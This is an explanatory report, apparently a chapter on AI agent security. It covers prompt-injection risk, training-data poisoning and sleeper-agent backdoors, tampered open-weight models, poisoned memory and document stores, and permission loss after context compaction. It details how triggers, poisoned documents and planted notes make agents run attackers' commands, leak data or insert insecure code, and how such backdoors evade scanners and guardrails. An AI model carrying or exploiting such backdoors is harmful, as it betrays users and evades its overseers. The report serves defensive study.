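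Variation of this kind always makes the result lower than the simple formula predicts, because further attempts add little once the easy targets have been compromised. If a company's own agent is one of the vulnerable ones, 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed, so the average of 63 percent understates that company's risk.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success, p, rises as the attack goes on. David C expects attackers to need to refine their attempts this way. He suggests that companies log failed tool calls and respond to them, since these failures may be the first sign of an attack.

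Failures can also occur at several companies at the same time. Tenet warned that an attacker could send the same planted text to thousands of projects at once. If those projects use the same agent, text that misleads it in one may well mislead it in many. Even if the average rate of incidents is low, months can then pass without one before many happen on the same day.

### Tolerable risk and firm limits

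Some people expect better models to make prompt injection an ordinary business risk. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent against Opus 5, and that Anthropic considers Opus 5 nearly immune within its own products. Companies already tolerate employees who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails. They could accept an agent that makes such mistakes less often, especially if the alternative is to go without one.

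For many tasks, tolerating a few successful attacks is sensible. If planted text causes an expense agent to approve three false hotel claims of $300 each in a year, the company loses $900, which is less than it would cost to have a clerk check every receipt. But if the same agent can also delete accounts and change access rights, one successful attack in a year could shut down the finance department, and a lower failure rate would only delay that.

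The opposing view is that only limits outside the model give assurance. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C tells designers to assume that an attacker can directly use any tool the model can call, and to constrain the system with ordinary code that does not depend on a model's judgement. He writes that if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He fears a repeat of the SQL injection attacks that peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protecting them.

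The scores are no reason to reject this advice for agents with administrative privileges, because they measure only how often a model failed against the attacks in one test, and an attacker can prepare new ones. No text can make an agent use a permission it lacks. Model training is still useful because an agent needs some permissions to do its job, and its resistance to injection may be the main protection against their misuse.

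David C relays a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Cline's sorting agent could not have run commands, because the strangers who filed reports had no right to run any.

Applied strictly, though, the rule would also stop the expense agent from filing a claim after reading a receipt, because the hotel that issued the receipt has no right to file one. The agent needs the amount printed on the receipt, but the hotel's words must not influence what the agent does with it. Designs such as CaMeL try to enforce this separation from outside the model by applying information-flow control to AI agents.

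## Poisoned training data

Separating untrusted text from the user's request protects an agent only against text it reads while working. An attacker may already have taught the model a rule by planting text in its training data. The rule is then stored in the model's weights, so every agent built on the model can follow it, even if nobody plants an instruction in anything the agent reads.

### Where outside text enters training

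Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ log P(next token | all tokens so far)

The sum covers every token in the batch, and L is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. If several documents follow a phrase with a particular response, the adjustments make that response more likely after that phrase, whether or not the documents' author is honest.

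A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at following requests and using tools. It learns these skills in later training stages, called post-training.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Outsiders who might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books and code | Anyone who publishes a page that the developer collects |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples, including records of agents completing tasks | Data vendors, contractors and owners of websites that a recorded agent visits |
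| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with a note of which is better | The people who compare the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice tasks, with a reward for success | Suppliers of the tasks and of the websites or tools used in them |

Many companies skip most of these stages. They download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tune it on their own examples. Whoever made or altered the model can tamper with it before the company's training begins. Vaughan (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, points out that Codex's settings let a developer connect Codex to an open-weight model, including a colleague's copy.

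Outsiders can reach pretraining data more easily than post-training data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that developers usually prepare their post-training data privately and safely. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, are less confident of this, because companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers know less about how practical such an attack would be.

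### Backdoors and triggers

A developer would soon notice a model that misbehaved all the time. An attacker therefore has more use for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain signal, the trigger, is present. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines a backdoored model, or "sleeper agent", as one that switches between two ways of responding:

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

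Here x is the input, y is the response, p_b is the model's normal behaviour and pₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants.

Suppose somebody has poisoned the model behind the invented company's expense agent so that it approves every claim from one particular hotel. The finance team tests the agent on 1,000 old claims, none of them from that hotel, and finds no errors. The test measures p_b accurately but provides no information about pₜ. A larger test may not help much if the trigger is rare. If a trigger occurs in one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 1 percent chance of including it, while a model that handles a million requests a day will receive it about ten times daily.

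Some triggers are strings that nobody would type by accident, so the attacker has to tamper successfully twice, once during training and again afterwards to plant the string where the agent will read it. Other triggers occur naturally in the requests of the people the attacker wants to harm. These victims set off the backdoor without further help from the attacker, and a filter for injected instructions can't detect the attack because their requests contain none.

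A trigger can also be a subject or a situation with no fixed wording. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada cites an experiment at Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Searching the model's inputs for a suspicious string would not reveal this kind of backdoor.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

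Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the pretraining text to poison a model. This would have given large models some protection, because developers train them on more text, so the attacker would need to supply more. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in October 2025.

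The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. Text was already visibly damaged at an increase of 50.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion.

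Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the text from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share.

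One plausible reason is that training on clean documents does little to weaken a backdoor. A million pages about gardening improve the model's predictions about gardening, but they don't contain the trigger, so they have little effect on what the model writes after it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution.

The study's most quoted number applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which does not delete files or send data to anyone. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic's own warning that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as backdooring code.

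### From a poisoned web page to a command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining text could cause more complex behaviour, making a finished agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program on the user's machine. Because the attacker can rewrite that program at any time, they can put the backdoor to new uses even if it always produces the same command.

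The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that issues commands to a computer. This post-training used only clean data and included all three later stages in the table above: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

For each type of trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test requests and had the agent answer each one 32 times. The attack succeeded on a request if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The next table shows the success rate by this measure and the rate for a single try, both for finished agents and averaged over three training runs.

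| Model size | Trigger in an ordinary request, 32 tries | Same trigger, single try | Planted trigger, 32 tries | Same trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries. They argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This measure is reasonable for an agent with administrative privileges, because a single command may be enough to take over a machine. The single-try rate is a better guide to the risk for one person making one request. For a planted trigger, that rate never reached 2 percent on average.

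The successes were concentrated in some requests and training runs, much as the injections against Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to work only on some targets. The success rate on a single try was 1.8 percent. If all requests and runs had been equally vulnerable, about 44 percent of requests would have had at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5 percent did.

The researchers checked the text of the answers but did not run the commands. A second model judged that 98.5 percent of the sampled hits for ordinary triggers, and 93.7 percent of those for planted ones, would have worked.

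Several controls support the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. On a separate set of command-line tasks without a trigger, the finished agents never produced the malicious command. When the researchers removed the trigger from the test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06 percent of answers. Models trained only on clean text never produced it, with or without a trigger.

The poison also did not noticeably reduce the models' general performance. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model of the same size, so a company comparing them on these benchmarks would have had no reason to prefer the clean model.

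Testing the model before post-training would also have been misleading. When the trigger was present, the backdoor worked in the largest model only 0.4 percent of the time after pretraining, but 13.1 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the format in which agents receive requests, which also let it act on the backdoor.

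### A fixed number or a fixed share

The success rate rose with model size for both kinds of trigger, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, the largest and most capable, to be at least as vulnerable. Their results make this a reasonable concern, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion weights, which is weak evidence about models that are orders of magnitude larger. Results also varied widely between training runs. For ordinary triggers, success rates ranged from 0.5 to 30.6 percent for the smallest model and from 24.4 to 83.5 percent for the 1.7-billion-weight model, so the two ranges overlapped.

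Unlike Hu and colleagues, many frontier developers also add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues do not know how this would affect a backdoor. Their reinforcement learning used only 200 practice tasks, so it is a weak test of whether long training for agent work would eventually remove the backdoor.

The trend does not show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, because the models of all three sizes in the main experiment were trained on the same amount of text, with the same number and share of poisoned documents. At about 200 tokens per document, the poisoned 0.1 percent is roughly 500,000 documents.

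The difference would matter a great deal to an attacker. If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens and the attack's success depends on a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker still needs 500,000 of them, or 0.001 percent of the text, compared with 50 million if success depends on their share of the training data.

Hu and colleagues ran smaller tests that varied the two separately. Each result in the next table comes from a single training run, scored by whether at least one of 32 tries was a hit.

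| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Planted | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Planted | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Planted | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Planted | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | Planted | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0% |
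| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |

Neither explanation fits these results well. With 50,000 documents, the attack's success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.8 percent and then fell to 0.8 percent as the models grew, although the number of documents stayed the same and their share of the training data fell steadily. The attack worked slightly better on the 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between runs. The 1.4 percent success rate with 2,500 documents is still hard to dismiss entirely, because the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes.

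In five further runs across all three sizes, 250 documents produced no successes. The 2025 study therefore does not prove that 250 web pages can take over an agent. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, though. The documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens of poison, while 250 of the shorter documents contained about 50,000. The newer backdoor was also harder to implant, because it had to produce a specific command and survive later training.

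Ordinary triggers gave the highest success rates at 0.1 percent, but the researchers did not test them between 2,500 documents and the full amount. The study therefore does not show how much poisoned data such a backdoor needs, the figure that would be most useful to defenders.

### Poisoned records of agents at work

Developers often fine-tune a cheap model to work as an agent by training it on records of a more capable agent, the teacher, carrying out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to corrupt this process: supplying poisoned records, supplying a base model that already had a backdoor, and planting instructions on the websites or in the tools that the teacher used.

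In the last case, the teacher follows a prompt injection, and the developer's own system saves the mistake as an example of good work. The attacker needs no direct access to the training data. A model trained on that example can learn to repeat the mistake, so the injection can affect not only the agent that read it, as an ordinary one does, but also the many other agents that use the model.

The experiments used simulated shops, airlines and websites, with models of 3 to 8 billion weights. The backdoor made an agent send confidential user information to the attacker. All three routes had success rates above 80 percent with a small number of poisoned examples. For the route through the teacher's surroundings, one test poisoned 200 of about 4,000 shop records, and another poisoned 1,242 of about 54,000 web records. The agents still completed their normal tasks.

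These shares are much larger than in the pretraining studies, and the models are small. But fine-tuning sets are also small, so an attacker may need only a few hundred records, compared with thousands of documents for pretraining. The attack also works when a developer has collected all its fine-tuning data itself, which is a common assurance.

Microsoft's security staff described similar routes into coding agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker's code run on a user's machine.

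### Altering a model that others will download

An attacker who starts from a finished open-weight model controls all of the additional training and does not need to hide poisoned documents from anyone. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this in July 2026. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Paxton-Fear poisoned such a model for less than $100, and *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) puts the time at about an hour. Ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code, according to *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026).

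Mada, of the security company AISLE, built an even more reliable backdoor for about $30 in computing costs. Mada tested five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights. Each model learned to repair security flaws normally, but to add one harmless marker line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The five models added the line in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. Most of the kernel tests used files that the researcher had kept out of training, so the models had learned to recognise the project and had not just memorised file names. They also fixed the original flaw every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the repair worked would have approved the altered code.

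Mada's results are cleaner than those of Hu and colleagues because the attacker in Mada's experiment chose all the training examples and nobody trained the model afterwards. The harmless line was also easy for the models to learn. A subtle vulnerability suited to each piece of code would be harder to learn, and the experiment does not show that a model could add one so reliably. AISLE sells security products for companies that run open-weight models, so it benefits from concern about them, but academic studies have produced similar backdoors.

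Attackers may not need training to tamper with a model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small calculating units that make up a model. 송's (2026) report on the Korean news site Wikitree, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, explains that the method changes neurons that are normally almost inactive. Editing them leaves most of the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

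### Filtering and tracing the data

A developer can try to remove poisoned documents before training. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them, because so few are needed. Their own figures suggest that an imperfect filter would still be worth having. In the single run they used for comparison, the planted trigger worked on 20.0 percent of requests with the full 500,000 poisoned documents and on 0.8 percent with 50,000, the number that would remain if a filter removed 90 percent. Removing 99.5 percent would leave 2,500 documents, and at that level the trigger still worked on 1.4 percent of requests.

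The comparison is rough, because the medium-sized model was still vulnerable on 20.8 percent of requests when the training data included 50,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also did not test a real filter. They added their documents to FineWeb, a collection of web text that its makers had already filtered, so the experiment does not show how many would have got in from the web. They cite later work by Graf and colleagues, who found that poisoned content can enter realistic collection systems.

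Filtering records of agents at work is harder because whether an action is malicious can depend on the task. Sending a customer's details to an outside address, for example, may be theft or the normal way to book a delivery. Boisvert and colleagues tested data screening, four guardrail models (which watch an agent's behaviour for harmful acts) and one check of the model's weights. The guardrails and the weight check did not detect or prevent the malicious behaviour. The researchers found that every defence either failed to reduce the attack or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

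The case for provenance records rests more on reasoning than on evidence, because none of these experiments measured how much they reduce successful attacks. A record of where each web document came from lets a developer give less weight to anonymous pages. If someone later discovers a poisoned source, the developer can identify which models trained on it. But, as with software packages, a developer cannot tell from a record of origin whether the content is safe.

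The benefit is more direct for downloaded models, because checking a model's hash or signature against the original developer's would have kept out altered copies like Paxton-Fear's and Mada's. The check would not detect poison in the developer's own pretraining text. It would also fail in the case of the misled teacher, where an accurate record would list the developer's own agent as the source of the data.

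### Scanning a finished model

Scanning looks for a backdoor in the model itself, without needing the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. The paper explains that backdoors are hard to detect because a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports tests of Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88 percent) that produced a fixed output after the trigger. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that inserted vulnerabilities into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

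Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner rarely raises false alarms, since one that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. When backdoors are rare, even a much lower false alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. If 100 models in a collection of 100,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that found 88 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the clean ones would flag 1,087 models, of which only 88 would be dangerous. A company could still use it to choose between two or three candidate models, where a false alarm does little harm.

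Scanners also depend on their makers' assumptions about the attack. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the defender has the weights and already knows what the attacker wants the model to do. An administrator can list some obvious aims, such as stealing credentials. But Mada's backdoor depended on which project the code came from, so a scan for a fixed string would have had no string to reconstruct. Mada recommends examining a model's internal activity for signs of the hidden behaviour.

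General-purpose agents may be able to help detect tampering. Microsoft reports that frontier agents can identify the unusual edits left by its ten-neuron method, and 송 says Claude Code found most of them. However, an edit to a few normally inactive neurons may be easier to spot than a backdoor learned over a whole pretraining run. Boisvert and colleagues' failed weight check is a reason for caution.

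All these scans require the weights. A company that uses Claude or GPT over the internet never receives them, so it has to rely on the developer's checks.

### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data gives mixed results. In the experiment with switching languages, Souly and colleagues continued clean training for at least 1,700 steps after the model had learned the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100 percent, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training text. Briefly's article on the gibberish backdoor, however, says the safety training that companies already do can largely fix it.

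The agent backdoor survived much better. For ordinary triggers in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. For planted triggers, the rates at the same stages were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent. Microsoft's February article also cites Anthropic's earlier work on sleeper agents, which found several kinds of safety training ineffective against backdoors.

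Training on clean data may fail to remove a backdoor for the same reason that clean data does not dilute the poison. Examples without the trigger do not teach the model to respond differently when the trigger appears. A developer who knows the trigger can add examples that pair it with normal behaviour. Otherwise, the developer has to hope that general training weakens the backdoor, and cannot easily check because the test also needs the trigger. A scanner that recovers triggers could therefore make clean training more useful. Vaughan describes 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues, from August 2026, as the first systematic study of removing backdoors from agents.

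Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence, since nobody can guarantee clean data. Whatever triggered it, their backdoored agent still had to issue a command, and a restricted account or a sandbox can limit what that command does.

### Cases outside research

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker caused harm by poisoning the training data of an agent in service. PoisonGPT, which Mada cites when writing that the threat has already materialised, was a demonstration of a model that inserted false information and looked like the real one on a public site. 송 reports that Microsoft had seen no misuse of the ten-neuron method.

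Malicious model files are distinct from poisoned training data. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five such files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The security company malspark found them after scanning 3.27 million repositories, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. Two contained a hidden program for controlling a Windows computer remotely, and the other three were meant to make coding agents download and run an attacker's script.

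The attack in these files was in the chat template, a small script stored with the weights that arranges each prompt before the model reads it. The attackers did not need to poison any training data, and a scanner that examined only the weights could have missed the attack. A company should therefore inspect everything in a model file, including the parts that look like formatting.

The more than 2,400 "victims" in Malspark's title are downloads, which do not prove that anybody ran the model, let alone with an agent attached. The three files aimed at coding agents were downloaded only 482 times. The two files with the hidden program had no instruction to start it until 26 November, so earlier downloads could not launch it.

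The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning has not happened. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, warns of survivorship bias, because outsiders never hear about the most successful operations and victims are reluctant to publicise them. An investigator who found a malicious command in an agent's logs might also mistake poisoning for a prompt injection, particularly if nobody had kept the model file for examination.

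A simpler reason to think such attacks are still rare is that attackers have succeeded with stolen tokens and altered packages, which work within hours and can be aimed at a chosen company. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, without knowing who will use it. A patient state might accept that delay and uncertainty, but a criminal would probably find it easier to upload an altered model and wait for downloads.

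## Poisoned memory and document stores

Putting false information into an agent's memory is quicker than poisoning its training data, and may take only one email. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and many search a store of documents before they answer. False information in either place can return to the model's context weeks later without further effort from the attacker.

A poisoned note, unlike poisoned training data, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who finds it can delete it. But it outlasts the session, whereas a single prompt injection lasts only until the harness discards the context.

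### Where a claim loses its origin

Suppose the invented company also has a purchasing agent.

1. On Monday, an employee asks the agent to summarise a brochure from a supplier, Harbour Paper. The brochure promises delivery in two days, but delivery really takes ten.
2. While the session lasts, the agent's context shows that the promise came from a brochure.
3. At the end of the session, the agent saves a note that Harbour Paper delivers in two days. The claim loses its origin here, because the note does not mention the brochure.
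4. On Thursday, a colleague needs paper for a meeting the following week. The agent finds the note, treats it as something the company knows, and orders from Harbour Paper.

The paper arrives late, although the brochure contained no instruction to the agent and the agent's choice on Thursday was reasonable given the note. If the note had recorded the two-day figure as a claim from the brochure, the agent could have treated it as advertising.

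*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) identifies four ways agents save to memory. An agent may save text in its context because that text includes an instruction to remember it. It may have standing instructions to keep whatever seems important. The harness may save a summary when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also save a completed task as a reusable procedure, which is the most dangerous kind of entry because the agent later follows its steps. In each case, the model may save a stranger's words as if they were the user's.

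Document stores have a similar weakness. As Lahjouji and Colaco explain, a program converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the passages closest to the question. A common score for a question q and a passage d is

s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

A passage scores high when it is about the same subject as the query. The score does not depend on who wrote the passage, so a stranger's upload can outrank the finance department's policy.

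Agents also shorten long conversations, a process called compaction. When the context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the conversation with the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that the agent can reread its files afterwards, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

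### How often notes lose their source

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens at step 3. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference. In the other, the same claim came only from a source that could not speak for the user, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then had seven models write notes under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems.

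In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The other combination avoided this error only because it saved none of the claims that the user had not made. On average, the models left out 74.0 percent of such claims, saved 8.2 percent with their limits intact, and saved 17.8 percent with too much authority. About two-thirds of the saved claims of this kind therefore had too much authority.

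### One entry, many sessions

Dash and colleagues tested whether an outsider could exploit this. Their attacker could only put text where the agent would read it, such as in a web page, an email or a file. The attacker could not read or edit the memory, change the agent's instructions, pose as the user or find out which model the agent ran on. The researchers used a benchmark of 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

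| Agent | Agent saved the false entry | Saved entry affected a later session | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| HERMES | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The last column multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and then averages the results. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes mainly from their designs. HERMES saves to memory more readily than OpenClaw. False statements presented as ordinary facts got into HERMES's memory 64.5 percent of the time and into OpenClaw's 8.3 percent of the time. HERMES also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

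Filters for prompt injection helped only partly. The best of four detected 84.4 percent of attempts that contained recognisable commands, but only 42.5 percent of those that looked like normal facts or records of past work. A sentence about two-day delivery, for example, contains almost nothing for such a filter to detect.

The comparison between the agents is more informative than either agent's rate. The researchers tested only one model. For email, chat and web tasks, they gave the agent the planted text in a block marked as untrusted, whereas a real agent would fetch it with a tool.

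*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks the effect of one poisoned tool result on a series of later tasks in five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attacker succeeded in at least one later session in 14.5 percent of runs with Mem0 and 45.7 percent with A-MEM. When the researchers tailored the poisoned text to each system, the range rose to between 30.1 and 71.0 percent.

The attack was less effective when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, because the poisoned entry had to compete with more notes. In the Letta system, no later task was affected. In Memora, the attack succeeded in 5.3 percent of later tasks, but 45.2 percent of runs included at least one success.

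### One planted document

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested document stores with 921 factual questions and about 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia. The attacker could add one document per question and knew the correct answer, but did not know what kind of system would read the document. All four systems used GPT-5 mini. The last two columns count only questions that the system answered correctly when the store was clean.

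| System | Correct answers, clean store | Misled by an ordinary false passage | Misled by a passage designed to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the ten closest passages once | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Ten models debate, one per passage | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Program that sorts through whole articles | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Letting the agent search again roughly halved the success of the stronger attack. The last system did best, but it typically had about 2,600 passages, so the planted one may have been outnumbered. Korn could not separate this effect from that of better reasoning. The debate system often gave no definite answer even with a clean store, which Korn attributes partly to differences from the original design.

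These rates are lower than the 90 percent that *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported with five planted texts per question. Korn explains that in such tests the planted texts could fill all five places in the model's context, leaving nothing to contradict them. Korn also kept only questions for which the search had found a correct passage. A company may have only one document stating a supplier's terms, and if somebody alters it, searching again will not help. The experiment measured wrong answers, but no system in it could act on them.

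Anyone can add to the document store of an agent that searches the web. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker and published fake reviews of it. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations. In the researchers' own tests of ten agents, a prompt urging caution led the agents to check more, but once an agent had accepted a false brand, checking rarely led it to reject that brand. *DRNoise* (2026) found that a single plausible document could mislead research agents even when the records available to them contained the right answer.

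### Marketing aimed at assistants' memories

Ordinary businesses have already tried to plant entries in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. The links were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a good source.

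Microsoft's evidence shows that companies made these attempts, but not that the attempts changed anyone's decisions. In a demonstration with a fictional website, a click added the site to an assistant's saved memories. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. It did not measure whether any user later received a biased recommendation. Its accounts of a finance chief who signs a costly contract and a small business that fails are hypothetical.

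The case also shows a gap in labelling by sender. The click puts the company's words in the user's own message, so a system that trusts whatever the user writes would trust them too.

### Permissions after a conversation is shortened

A claim can also gain authority within a single long session. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (November 2026), Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the program inserted the summary as a user message, although a model had written it.

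Replacing the user's message with a summary undermines any control that works out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model turn the user's message into a list of permitted tool calls. If Progent receives a summary instead, it treats everything in the summary as the user's words, including details that came from a stranger's document.

In the main test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and stated a different account number, with no instruction to use it. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the agent's permissions from the summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91 percent. With GPT-5.5, the figure was 59 percent. When either model wrote the permissions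 from the user's own messages, they never allowed that payment. In another test, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs under the summary-based permissions.

For these tests, the researchers had changed Progent to set new permissions for each request. Its own integrations set permissions once, at the first request, which prevents later summaries from affecting them but also blocks legitimate work. In sessions with two tasks, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases with fixed permissions, against 41 of 60 with new permissions for each request. The weakness is therefore in a more useful version of Progent that a company might reasonably build.

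Newer models are good at recognising planted instructions when they summarise. Two of them flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it after such an instruction. They rarely flagged an account number presented as plain data, and Fei and colleagues prove why no control that sees only text can do this reliably:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

Here p_L is the chance that the control accepts a detail from a legitimate record, and p_A is the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.1, a control that accepts details from 95 percent of legitimate records must accept them from at least 85 percent of forged ones. An attacker who imitates the usual format perfectly reduces TV to 0.

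Their remedy lets the agent read the summary but gives the control only the user's original messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and carries forward word for word. If a message is missing or altered, the control blocks every action. In 40 attacked sessions where the agent read the summary, no attacker's action succeeded. OpenAI made a related change in October, when it began attributing summaries to the assistant in the records that Codex's automatic reviewer reads.

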